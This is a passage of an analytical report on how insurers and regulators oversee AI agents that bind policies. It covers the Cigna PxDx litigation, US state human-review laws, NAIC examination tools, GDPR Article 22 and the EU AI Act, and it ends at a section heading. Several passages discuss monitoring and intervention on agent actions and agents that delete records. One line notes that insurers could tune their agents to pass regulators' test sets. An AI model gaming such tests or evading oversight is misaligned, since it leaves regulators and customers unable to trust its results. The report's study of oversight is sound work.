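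In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had not yet decided whether signing off on a batch counts as a medical director's decision.

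It is also hard to tell how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that a House committee chair pointed to the high rate of successful appeals. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those who did probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

Another Cigna doctor's experience suggests that careful review can catch errors that would lead to denials. Debby Day said she kept finding mistakes in files, such as the wrong name or body part (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She says her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

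An underwriter who has to approve 2,000 policies a day would be in much the same position as Cigna's doctors. In both jobs an employer can measure speed far more easily than accuracy, and a signature doesn't show that anyone opened the file. To check whether an insurer's review is real, an examiner should therefore ask for the time spent on each file and the share of recommendations that reviewers changed.

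Insurers, though, have a stronger reason to review acceptances properly than claim denials, because refusing a valid claim may save them money, while accepting a bad risk loses it. This reason is weaker for an MGA that earns commission on each policy while the insurer pays the claims. Mistaken acceptances can also take longer to come to light. Van Terheyden knew about the denial as soon as he opened the letter, but a wrongly accepted customer has nothing to complain about until there is a loss. PxDx also only matched codes, so it is closer to the old car insurance website than to an agent that interprets an inspection report.

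### Why the law protects people who are refused

State legislators have responded to cases like Cigna's mostly by requiring a qualified person to make or review denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Several states passed related laws in 2025.

| State law | Rule for health coverage decisions |
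|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must individually review a medical-necessity denial and use independent judgement |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
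| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |

In a case like Cigna's, a quick click by a doctor might satisfy Nebraska's rule, because the software would no longer be the only basis for the denial, but it would be much harder to defend in Arizona, which requires individual review. None of these laws appears to set a minimum review time or require proof that the reviewer read the records. Before SB 1120, California required a physician or similar professional to make medical-necessity denials, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. So a legal duty to involve a person may not by itself prevent nominal review.

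Florida's 2026 bill on claim denials would have gone beyond health insurance. None of these measures requires a person to approve an acceptance. The Texas Department of Insurance's bulletin is unusual because the department expects a person to agree with all consequential decisions made by AI, whether they are acceptances or denials. Broader rules, such as the NAIC's Model Bulletin and the EU's duty of human oversight, also aren't limited to denials.

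There are sensible reasons to treat refusals and acceptances differently. A patient refused treatment may suffer immediately, while a customer accepted for insurance has received what they asked for. Legislators can also expect insurers to protect themselves from bad risks. Requiring a person to review every acceptance would slow millions of simple sales, including the car and travel policies that software has issued for years without much trouble.

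But a wrong acceptance can also hurt the customer. Suppose a 50-year-old has had a $500,000 life policy for 20 years and applies for a cheaper one. The application asks about heart problems, and the customer says no, having forgotten an abnormal test that appears in the uploaded medical records. An AI agent misses the contradiction and accepts the application, so the customer drops the old policy. A year later the customer dies. American life insurers can usually contest a policy over false statements in its first two years, so the family may have to fight for the money. If the insurer had refused the application, the family would have received $500,000 from the old policy.

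The bakery's owner would also have been better off with a refusal in July, because the policy might not cover the months of lost trade even if the insurer pays the whole $300,000.

A customer can also be accepted for the wrong policy. Husch Blackwell gives the example of an AI tool that routinely recommends too little coverage and steers people in some postcodes towards more expensive products. A law that applied only to refusals wouldn't protect any of these customers.

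Sometimes the cost of a wrong approval falls on someone other than the approver. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). The employers fund their own health plans, so they pay when the administrator approves a claim it shouldn't have. The dispute is about claims, but an insurer that lets an MGA bind its policies faces a similar risk.

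### Whether people should keep the authority to bind

LOMA, an education and research body for the life insurance industry, says in its *Executive Summary* of a white paper on agentic AI that binding authority and coverage denials should remain "human-owned for the foreseeable future". It describes them as high-stakes, irreversible decisions and calls for mandatory human approval of any irreversible or regulated action. Unlike the state laws, LOMA treats accepting and refusing coverage as equally serious.

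LOMA's argument that a person should own the decision is strong for life insurance. A life insurer generally can't cancel a policy while the customer keeps paying, so a mistake may last for decades. The argument is weaker for a renter's policy, which the insurer can usually cancel with notice if it finds the error early. LOMA also doesn't say what owning the decision involves. It could mean that an underwriter has to read every file, or only that an executive has to answer for the agent's rules. Some life insurers already automate approvals or denials, and they would have to stop if an underwriter had to read every file.

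The insurance broker Lockton doubts that human safeguards will keep working as AI agents carry out transactions by themselves, and warns that this could change how insurers underwrite and price the businesses using them (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). *Commercial Insurance Embraces AI While Preserving Human Oversight* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that earlier Lockton research described commercial insurance decisions shrinking from weeks to minutes. The insurer Chubb tells its customers that AI incidents can unfold faster than people respond and that the same error can repeat across many transactions.

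Lockton and Chubb make money from insurance against such risks, but the arithmetic of review capacity supports their argument. If an insurer sells policies faster without adding staff, reviewers have less time for each file, until their approval is little of a check. The insurer can hire more reviewers, slow sales, or have people review only the decisions that most need their attention.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to choose. They argue that companies should put human oversight where it reduces expected loss and shouldn't keep it as "a default liability shield". Their subject is insurance for the damage that AI agents cause, such as deleted databases, but the rule would work for binding too:

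Review a decision if the expected loss avoided ≥ the cost of the review

The method starts with the record of an AI agent's actions on one task for one customer. Fixed rules score each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly any damage could be traced to it. An action that only reads data scores zero because it can't cause a loss the insurance would cover. The method then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the insurance terms to estimate the expected loss.

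Xu and colleagues tested this on records of 1,000 real coding tasks. Their method intervened in 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers intervened in 51.3%. Both reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to about $3,100, which for the method was 72% lower than with no intervention. In a simulated portfolio, the method also reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. More accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when an intervention stopped the agent from acting.

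The rule supports a careful review for the bakery. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has made a serious mistake, the mistake adds $3,000 a year to expected claims, and an underwriter would catch half of such mistakes. The review avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $30, and costs about $22. If a mistake on a renter's policy adds only $50 to expected claims, a review avoids an expected loss of 50 cents, so even a review that costs $5.60 isn't worthwhile.

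The results are less conclusive than they look. The comparison was with AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how well human reviewers would do. Loss sizes came from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers have no large record of claims caused by AI agents. Experts who audited 300 loss labels accepted 295 unchanged but couldn't confirm the dollar amounts, and the pricing test measured success against losses generated by the paper's own rules. Almost all the real tasks were in coding. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, which an agent that binds small-business policies could have.

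The method's risk score is also weak at telling good runs from bad ones. On 5,000 coding tasks it achieved 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an underwriting score were no better, many wrong acceptances would never reach a reviewer, especially those that looked as ordinary as the bakery's.

A larger problem is that the insurer may count only its own losses. If it can rescind the policy after a fire, wrongly accepting an application may cost it almost nothing, so a review would not seem worthwhile by this calculation. The customer could still lose $300,000. A regulator that let insurers choose which decisions to review this way would need to make them count the customer's loss too.

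## How US regulators examine an insurer's AI agents

State insurance departments can check an insurer's claim that somebody reviews what its AI agent does. They can examine the insurer, which includes demanding its files and questioning its staff. For AI, they can draw on two NAIC documents. The Model Bulletin describes the controls insurers should have, and the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a questionnaire for finding out whether an insurer has them.

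### Market conduct and financial examinations

A market conduct examination is a review of how an insurer treats its customers. Examiners check sales, underwriting, complaints and claims, usually by counting the errors in a sample of files. Any state where the insurer does business can carry out an examination, which may cover the whole company or a single practice.

A financial examination assesses whether the insurer can pay its claims. The insurer's home state normally leads the examination, which takes place at least once every five years. Examiners study the company's reserves, investments and internal controls. Between examinations, analysts at the state's insurance department review the company's financial statements.

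Both kinds of examination could easily miss the bakery's policy. A $300,000 fire is too small to affect most insurers' solvency. Market conduct examiners do check whether an insurer followed its own underwriting guidelines, but the NAIC's handbook for them uses benchmark error rates of 7% for claims and 10% for most other work. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly binds 2% of its policies would be well below either benchmark.

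A generous benchmark for errors makes some sense for people, whose mistakes tend to be scattered, but less for an AI agent, which may repeat one misreading in every similar file.

### What the Model Bulletin expects

The NAIC adopted the Model Bulletin in December 2023. According to the NAIC, the bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance law, including the law on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions that AI makes or supports. It also says each insurer should have a written programme for using AI responsibly, called an AIS Program, with controls proportionate to the risk. Senior managers who answer to the board should be in charge of it.

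The Bulletin doesn't require a person to make or approve any decision. It treats the extent of human involvement as one factor in how strong the controls should be, along with the kind of decision, the possible harm to consumers, how well the insurer can explain the result and how much it relies on outside suppliers. An insurer can therefore let an AI agent bind policies alone if its other controls are strong enough. The Texas bulletin is stricter because it expects a person to agree with every consequential decision.

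An insurer remains responsible for decisions made with a supplier's AI. Under the Bulletin, the insurer should investigate the supplier before using its AI. The contract should also, where appropriate and available, include terms that give the insurer audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators. A small insurer that rents a model from a large AI company may be unable to get such terms.

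The NAIC can't make law, so the Bulletin takes effect only where a state issues it, and even there it is guidance on how to comply with existing statutes. To fine an insurer that has no AIS Program, a department would probably still have to show that the insurer had broken one of those statutes. But the lack of a program would give examiners a good reason to examine the insurer more closely.

By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the Bulletin (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). The number may have grown since, and some of the other states, such as Texas, have their own guidance.

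### The Supplement, exhibit by exhibit

The Supplement is optional, and regulators can remove or add questions. It adds to examiners' existing handbooks, which still determine whom they examine. Version 5.0, which the NAIC presented at the end of August 2026, has four exhibits.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how much AI it uses in each part of its business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. It gives separate counts of models with a direct consumer impact and models with a material financial impact. Regulators can also ask for an inventory of models, with the insurer's own rating of each model's risk before any controls.

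"Direct consumer impact" covers automated and augmented decisions on matters such as eligibility, premiums and claim denials. It therefore includes both AI agents that bind policies and those that only make recommendations to an underwriter.

Version 5.0 also defined agentic AI as systems that work toward an objective over several steps "without requiring human input at each stage", for example by choosing an action, observing the result and adjusting. That would cover the bakery's agent, but Exhibit A counts generative and agentic models in the same column. A "1" in the underwriting row could mean a program that summarises medical records or one that commits the insurer to $1 million of risk, and the examiner has to read the description of the use to tell which. The exhibit also counts models rather than decisions, so it records an agent that binds 2,000 policies a day the same way as one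 that binds ten.

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program and comes in two versions. The narrative version has the most useful questions for this subject. It asks how the insurer assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its AI systems. For systems with a direct consumer impact, it asks:

- whether there is a human in the loop
- whether the system handles a high volume of transactions
- how the insurer finds and resolves errors
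- whether the insurer reduced staff when it introduced the system

The checklist version includes none of these questions. It has 16 items on whether the programme addresses matters such as privacy, staff training, complaints and suppliers, and the insurer can answer most of them with a document name and a page number. A regulator who chose the checklist because it was quicker could finish Exhibit B without learning that no person approves the policies.

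In Exhibit C, regulators ask for details of each high-risk model, including its version, supplier, known limitations, testing and date of the last test. They also ask whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions, so the answers could reveal what the checklist missed. But the insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk". One of the main grounds is a possible "Adverse Consumer Outcome", which the Supplement defines as a decision that harms a consumer and violates an insurance standard. Accepting a bakery that the guidelines exclude may violate no such standard, so an insurer could in good faith rate its binding agent as moderate risk.

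Exhibit D lists 24 types of data that a model might use, from aerial photographs to voice analysis, and has another row for anything the regulator wants to add. The list suits a pricing model trained on millions of records, but it suits the bakery's agent much less well because the document that mattered there was an inspection report from one applicant, and the list has no row for inspection reports.

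### The pilot and the unfinished text

Twelve states began testing the Supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot was due to end in September. The states' regulators met nearly every week. Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The companies involved could comment through a survey.

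The pilot led the NAIC to revise its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. According to the supplement's list of revisions, version 5.0 made the request for a model inventory explicit and added the questions on explainability and on how insurers oversee suppliers' models. It also has new guidance on machine learning and separate columns for generalized linear models, which should make insurers' answers easier to compare than those in the NAIC's earlier surveys.

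The NAIC planned to publish version 6.0 in October for 14 days of comment and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its Fall National Meeting in Dallas. The tentative agenda in the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists a one-hour Working Group meeting on November 16. It is unclear what insurers said about version 6.0 or whether the NAIC adopted a final text, so the questions may have changed since version 5.0.

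The Working Group has also lost its chair, Nathan Houdek, who left office as Wisconsin's insurance commissioner on December 4, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026). The state's governor-elect will be able to choose a permanent commissioner.

### What AM Best would want to see

Imsirovic's presentation to the Working Group in August went further than the Supplement on what counts as evidence. It was for discussion only and didn't change how AM Best rates insurers. According to the NAIC minutes, he named five factors that should determine how closely an insurer governs an AI system:

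1. how important the decision is to a consumer or to the insurer's finances
2. how much the system can do by itself
3. whether the insurer can explain a particular result or action
4. how quickly the system can change, either gradually or through a supplier's update
5. how far the insurer depends on an outside company, and whether it can test or override that company's system

An AI agent that binds small-business policies would do badly on the first two, and often on the rest. Imsirovic would look for evidence that the insurer had tested the agent's permissions and had logs good enough to reconstruct what happened. He would also look for a stop switch that returns the process to a safe state, a person with authority to override the agent, and an example of someone challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. Version 5.0 includes questions about autonomy, reversibility and testing,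 but none directly about logs, tested permissions or a stop switch.

The request for an example is useful because it requires the insurer to show that an employee has actually overruled the AI, not just that its policy allows it. One example is still weak evidence that reviewers catch most errors.

Imsirovic also warned that a system can become more capable while the model stays the same. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could similarly give its agent more attempts, new tools or a higher limit without changing the version number in Exhibit C, so an examiner should also ask what has changed around the model.

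Commissioner Houdek asked where companies struggle most, and Imsirovic said that too many add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. After a successful pilot, more people start to use the tool, and the company notices only later that it hasn't updated its procedures. Imsirovic made the remark about scarce documentation when Commissioner Doug Ommen of Iowa asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing. AM Best has no official process for collecting such documentation.

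Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada asked whether insurers consider how badly a failure could harm the whole company. He compared a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to save space. Imsirovic replied that companies that adopted AI early tend to have better controls, and that he worries more about newcomers. A wrongly bound policy falls between Stolyarov's two examples, because the insurer can correct it only until a loss occurs.

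Joshua Hershman of Connecticut asked whether oversight should depend on the type of AI or on the risk. Imsirovic said it should depend on the risk. That seems right, though this approach relies heavily on the insurer's description of what its agent does.

### Testing the questions on the bakery

Suppose an examiner sends the Supplement to the bakery's insurer in August, after the agent binds the policy but before the fire. The insurer answers honestly and has well-written internal policies.

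| Question | Possible answer | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| How many agentic or generative models affect underwriting? | One | No, but it shows where to look |
| How does the insurer assess autonomy and reversibility? | The agent binds up to $1 million alone, and the insurer can cancel with notice | No |
| Is there a human in the loop, and how does the insurer find errors? | No, but an employee rereads 50 files a day | Only if the examiner asks what the employee found |
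| Did the insurer reduce staff? | Yes, it closed the team that phoned applicants about their inspection reports | Possibly |
| How did the insurer test the model? | It agreed with underwriters on 96% of files | Only if the examiner reads the other 4% |
| What data does the model use? | Location, past losses and weather | No |

The question about staff could be the most revealing of the six. For example, if the insurer once paid people to ask whether an electrician had replaced an electrical panel, an examiner can ask what does that work now.

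A good policy would satisfy most of the other questions. The insurer can truthfully say it has a board-approved programme, trains its staff, tests its models and tracks complaints, though the bakery's owner has no reason to complain yet. Some of Imsirovic's evidence would also look fine, since the $800,000 of cover was within the agent's permissions and the stop switch works.

An examiner would find the fault by comparing the agent's log with the inspection report, and could do this for a sample of files. If 2% of files contain a similar error, a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. A much better method, impossible with paper files, would be to search all the logs for "replaced" and all the reports for "scheduled", then read the files that have both.

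Examiners could also test the agent directly by writing a fictional application from a bakery with a recalled panel and a planned replacement, then asking the insurer to run it on a copy of the system that can't issue real policies. If the agent accepted the application, the insurer couldn't use its policy documents to explain away the result. Examiners would have to think of the right test cases, but a shared set of a few hundred would cost little compared with an examination. States would need to keep the set secret and change it often, or insurers would tune their agents to pass.

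### What the trade groups objected to

Before the pilot started, groups representing life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies objected to its terms in a letter of December 5, 2025. They complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no set length, that regulators could use the tool in either kind of examination, and that companies could apparently face penalties for what they disclosed (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The signatories, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA, asked to comment on version 3.0 before any state began.

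Regulators addressed some of these concerns. The NAIC's (2026) February plan scheduled the pilot for March to September. According to the NAIC (2026) minutes, Houdek said that month that the scope was deliberately broad so that the states could learn enough to narrow it later, and he promised another chance to comment before any final vote. Coral Manning of Wisconsin suggested wording to clarify that the governance questions don't create new requirements. Version 5.0 keeps a similar statement and includes an instruction for regulators to cite the laws that keep the answers confidential.

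The worry about penalties was harder to settle because the February plan left states free to take other regulatory action on AI during the pilot, and some states used the questions in real examinations. Mondaq's legal commentary *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a request as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry".

The trade groups had a fair point, since a company that expects punishment for a candid answer will give a guarded one. But a promise never to act on the answers would be worse, because the regulator would have to act if an insurer disclosed that its agent was binding coverage on hundreds of buildings with recalled panels. A reasonable compromise would be to give companies time to correct problems they disclose themselves, as long as no customer has lost money.

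### Whether to turn the guidance into law

The NAIC hasn't decided whether to follow the Bulletin with a model law on AI. When it asked for views in 2025, insurers' associations mostly argued that existing law was enough and that a new one would be premature, while consumer advocates wanted binding rules. The Working Group was still discussing next steps that autumn, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). Colorado's commissioner was still pressing for a model law in August 2026.

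State legislators, through the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), have worked on a rival model act on insurers' use of AI. In a letter that July, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025) pointed out that it was based on a failed Florida bill. That bill was about human review of claim denials, so an act that followed it closely would do little about wrongly bound policies.

The best argument for a law is that a regulator could enforce it directly. If a statute required insurers to log every policy an AI agent binds, a missing log would be a violation in itself, rather than only a bad sign, as it is under the Bulletin. The argument against a law is that legislatures are slow and the details would soon be out of date. The NAIC's definition of agentic AI is only a few months old, and a detailed state AI law passed in 2023 would probably have been written for pricing models. This is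 a good reason to keep a law short, but a duty to keep records and be able to stop the agent would probably remain useful.

### Suppliers that many insurers share

Regulators who examine one insurer at a time can miss a fault in software that many insurers use. Imsirovic called this reliance on common software "shared dependency", which also includes relying on the same suppliers, models, data and cloud providers.

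Suppose 30 insurers rent the same underwriting agent, and an update that none of them made causes it to treat planned repairs as finished. If each insurer binds 100 policies a day and 2% are affected, each gets two bad policies a day and may dismiss them as ordinary errors. There are 60 a day across the market, but no insurer can see the pattern by itself.

Imsirovic reduced the problem for a single insurer to whether it understands how the system behaves, whether it can test the system and step in, and how hard the system would be to replace. The last is easy to neglect, but an insurer that has closed its underwriting team can't simply switch off a faulty agent and go back to people.

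In December 2025 a separate NAIC group published a draft framework for regulating companies that sell data and models to insurers, as Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) reported. These suppliers would have to register with regulators. In March 2026 the group said it expected to keep that requirement to identify suppliers and ensure a minimum of governance, but would discuss narrowing it, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

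Regulators couldn't tell from registration alone which insurers had the faulty agent. They ask for the supplier's name in Exhibit C, so they could combine those answers with the registration record and warn the other 29 insurers once one found the fault. That would work only if the states shared answers they hold under separate confidentiality laws, and if insurers had rated the agent risky enough to list.

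### Whether federal moves against state AI laws reach insurance

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, and told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later, states were increasingly passing such laws anyway and Congress had stalled.

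State insurance rules have unusual protection from federal attempts to override state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI rules would therefore probably leave state insurance rules in force. The Act also makes it hard to argue that a state's insurance law unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law.

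The protection is weaker for a general state AI law that happens to cover insurers, because the state didn't pass it to regulate insurance. The Model Bulletin is in a better position because it mostly explains how older insurance statutes apply, and those statutes would still prohibit unfair practices if a court struck out every mention of AI.

Congress could remove the protection by naming insurance in a new law, as it did in the E-SIGN Act.

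## European and British rules on decisions made by machine

US insurance regulators mostly examine the insurer. EU regulators do too, but EU law also gives people rights against decisions that software makes about them, and the UK has kept a looser version of those rights. Of the three, the UK goes furthest in holding individual executives accountable for what their firms do.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

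Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to some decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions: the decision is about an individual, it is based only on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. When an AI agent sells a renter's policy without human involvement, the sale probably meets all three, since a contract has legal effects. Article 22 covers acceptances as well as denials, while the American state laws on human review mostly cover denials.

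GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the exceptions. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

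Most insurers would rely on the contract exception, but showing that an automated decision was "necessary" is difficult because an insurer that employs underwriters could usually have asked one to decide. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities read the word narrowly but accepted that volume can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. An insurer that sells 2,000 travel policies a day can make a similar argument, but one that gets 20 life insurance applications a day probably can't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed treating an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it, which would resolve most of this uncertainty in insurers' favour.

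The rule is stricter for health data. Even if the contract exception applies, software can't decide alone on the basis of someone's medical records unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent must also be freely given. A life insurer that offers policies only through its AI agent may struggle to show this, so it should keep a human underwriter available for applicants who refuse consent.

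### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice took a tougher view of automated decisions than Ireland's data protection guidance seems to take. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens without human intervention, which sounds as though any human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22.

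SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority and went to court after the authority declined to act.

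The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog explains, it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise neither company would have owed OQ much of an answer, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

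Suppose a life insurer buys a health score from a supplier, and its AI agent rejects nearly every applicant who scores below 600. Under the ruling, both the supplier and the insurer have probably made automated decisions. If the insurer replaced the agent with an underwriter who followed the score just as closely, the supplier's score would still count as a decision. The case concerned an outside agency, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an insurer produces its own score, though an underwriter who nearly always accepts that score is hardly making the decision.

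It can be hard to tell how strongly an AI agent draws on a score, because it might weigh the score against 20 other facts and do so differently each time. The insurer could test this by rerunning several hundred old applications with only the score changed. If nearly all the decisions change, the score is decisive in practice, even if the agent was instructed to consider the whole file.

In 2025 the same court ruled on a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. An insurer whose agent judges files for itself will find such an explanation hard to provide, because the agent's account of its reasoning may be wrong.

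### When the customer is a company

The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), so if a company owns the bakery, the company has no right to human intervention under Article 22. If the owner is a sole trader, information about the business is also information about the owner, and Article 22 probably applies.

An insurer might also check a director's personal credit record before insuring the company. The director can ask to see that data but would find it much harder to contest the decision, because it concerns the company. Insurers could avoid these distinctions by offering the same review to every small business.

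### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, most of which it lists in an annex. The annex's only entry for insurance covers systems intended for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny or revoke cover, or on what terms to offer it. Under this reading, a system that does this falls under the entry even if it does not set the price.

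| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Accepting or pricing a life policy | Yes |
| Accepting or pricing health, accident or sickness cover | Yes |
| Long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Life cover that repays a loan | Yes |
| Personal pensions with a significant effect on income in old age | Yes |
| Insurance-based investment products | No |
| Car and home insurance | No |
| Deciding health insurance claims | No |
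| Designing a life product without assessing individuals | No |

The entry clearly covers an AI agent that binds life policies. The bakery's agent is outside it because it sold property cover, and the buyer may have been a company, which would also exclude it.

Some of the Act's boundaries are odd. Drivers in the EU must have car insurance, so a driver rejected by every insurer's software can't legally drive, yet the Act treats those rejections as lower risk. American state legislators have concentrated on decisions about health claims, but this entry excludes them, so it wouldn't cover a system like Cigna's. If an AI agent checks a death claim, finds a false answer in the original application and recommends cancelling the policy, it seems to move from handling a claim to revoking cover.

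The pensions industry disputes the draft guidelines' inclusion of pensions. PensionsEurope (2026) argued in July that the Act doesn't mention them and that the Commission can't add them through guidance. Its point about the wording is reasonable, and the final guidelines may differ from the draft.

An insurer probably couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On that reading, the three-agent system that Richardson and colleagues tested would be high-risk if an insurer used it to assess people for life insurance.

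### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against automation bias, override or reverse a particular result, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. A separate article requires the insurer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

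Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each insurance policy. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, it does generally require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required similar approval for insurance but didn't, so having a person who monitors the agent and can step in might be enough.

The power to reverse a result would be the hardest to provide, because a life insurer can cancel a policy in few circumstances. The insurer could instead delay the start of cover by a day or two for larger policies, so that the overseer could reverse the decision before cover begins. That would leave some applicants uninsured for longer, so the insurer would need to warn them not to drop an old policy too soon.

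None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

Systems already in use on that date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A life insurer that launches an AI agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties until it significantly changes the agent's design. Insurers will probably argue that installing a newer model isn't a significant change, although it can alter which applicants they accept. The exemption gives insurers a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

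The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, and they cover every type of insurance. The maker of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

### Solvency II and the duty to know the product

For the bakery, as for car and home insurance, most of the relevant law is ordinary insurance law. The Solvency II Directive governs how insurers manage their finances and business. It requires effective internal controls and keeps insurers fully responsible for their obligations when they outsource work. It applies whether the insurer runs the AI agent itself or rents it, unlike the NAIC's model act on managing general agents, which covers only outside firms.

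Solvency II also requires the people who run an insurer, or who are responsible for key functions such as compliance and actuarial work, to be fit for the job. The insurer must tell its supervisor who they are. The directive doesn't require any of them to approve an insurance policy.

The Insurance Distribution Directive covers sales and is broader than the American definitions of selling and soliciting. Under the directive, a comparison website can count as a distributor if customers can buy a policy through it, even indirectly, and the site's owner earns money from this. A company that connects a chatbot to insurers' checkouts would have trouble arguing that it only provides information.

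Employees who sell insurance must know the products and complete at least 15 hours of training a year. If an insurer replaced 200 of them with an AI agent, it would no longer have to provide at least 3,000 hours of training a year, since software isn't an employee. But the managers responsible for sales must still have the necessary knowledge. The insurer must also make someone responsible for its training policies, and the insurance supervisor can ask for that person's name. The supervisor could reasonably expect whoever writes the agent's instructions to meet the same standard as the staff it replaced.

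The Directive's most useful rule for unattended sales requires the seller to establish the customer's "demands and needs" before a sale, using information the customer provides. Any policy the seller proposes must be consistent with them. The rule applies even if the seller gives no advice, and it protects businesses as well as consumers, except for large commercial risks.

If the bakery's owner says that losing a month's trade would ruin the business, and the AI agent sells a policy that doesn't cover lost trade, the seller has probably broken the rule, even though the owner was accepted and has nothing to appeal. An agent could identify a customer's needs better than an old web form because it can ask follow-up questions. The rule wouldn't apply to the mistake about the electrical panel, because the owner got the fire cover they wanted, even though the insurer should have refused it.

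### EIOPA's opinion and its work on agents

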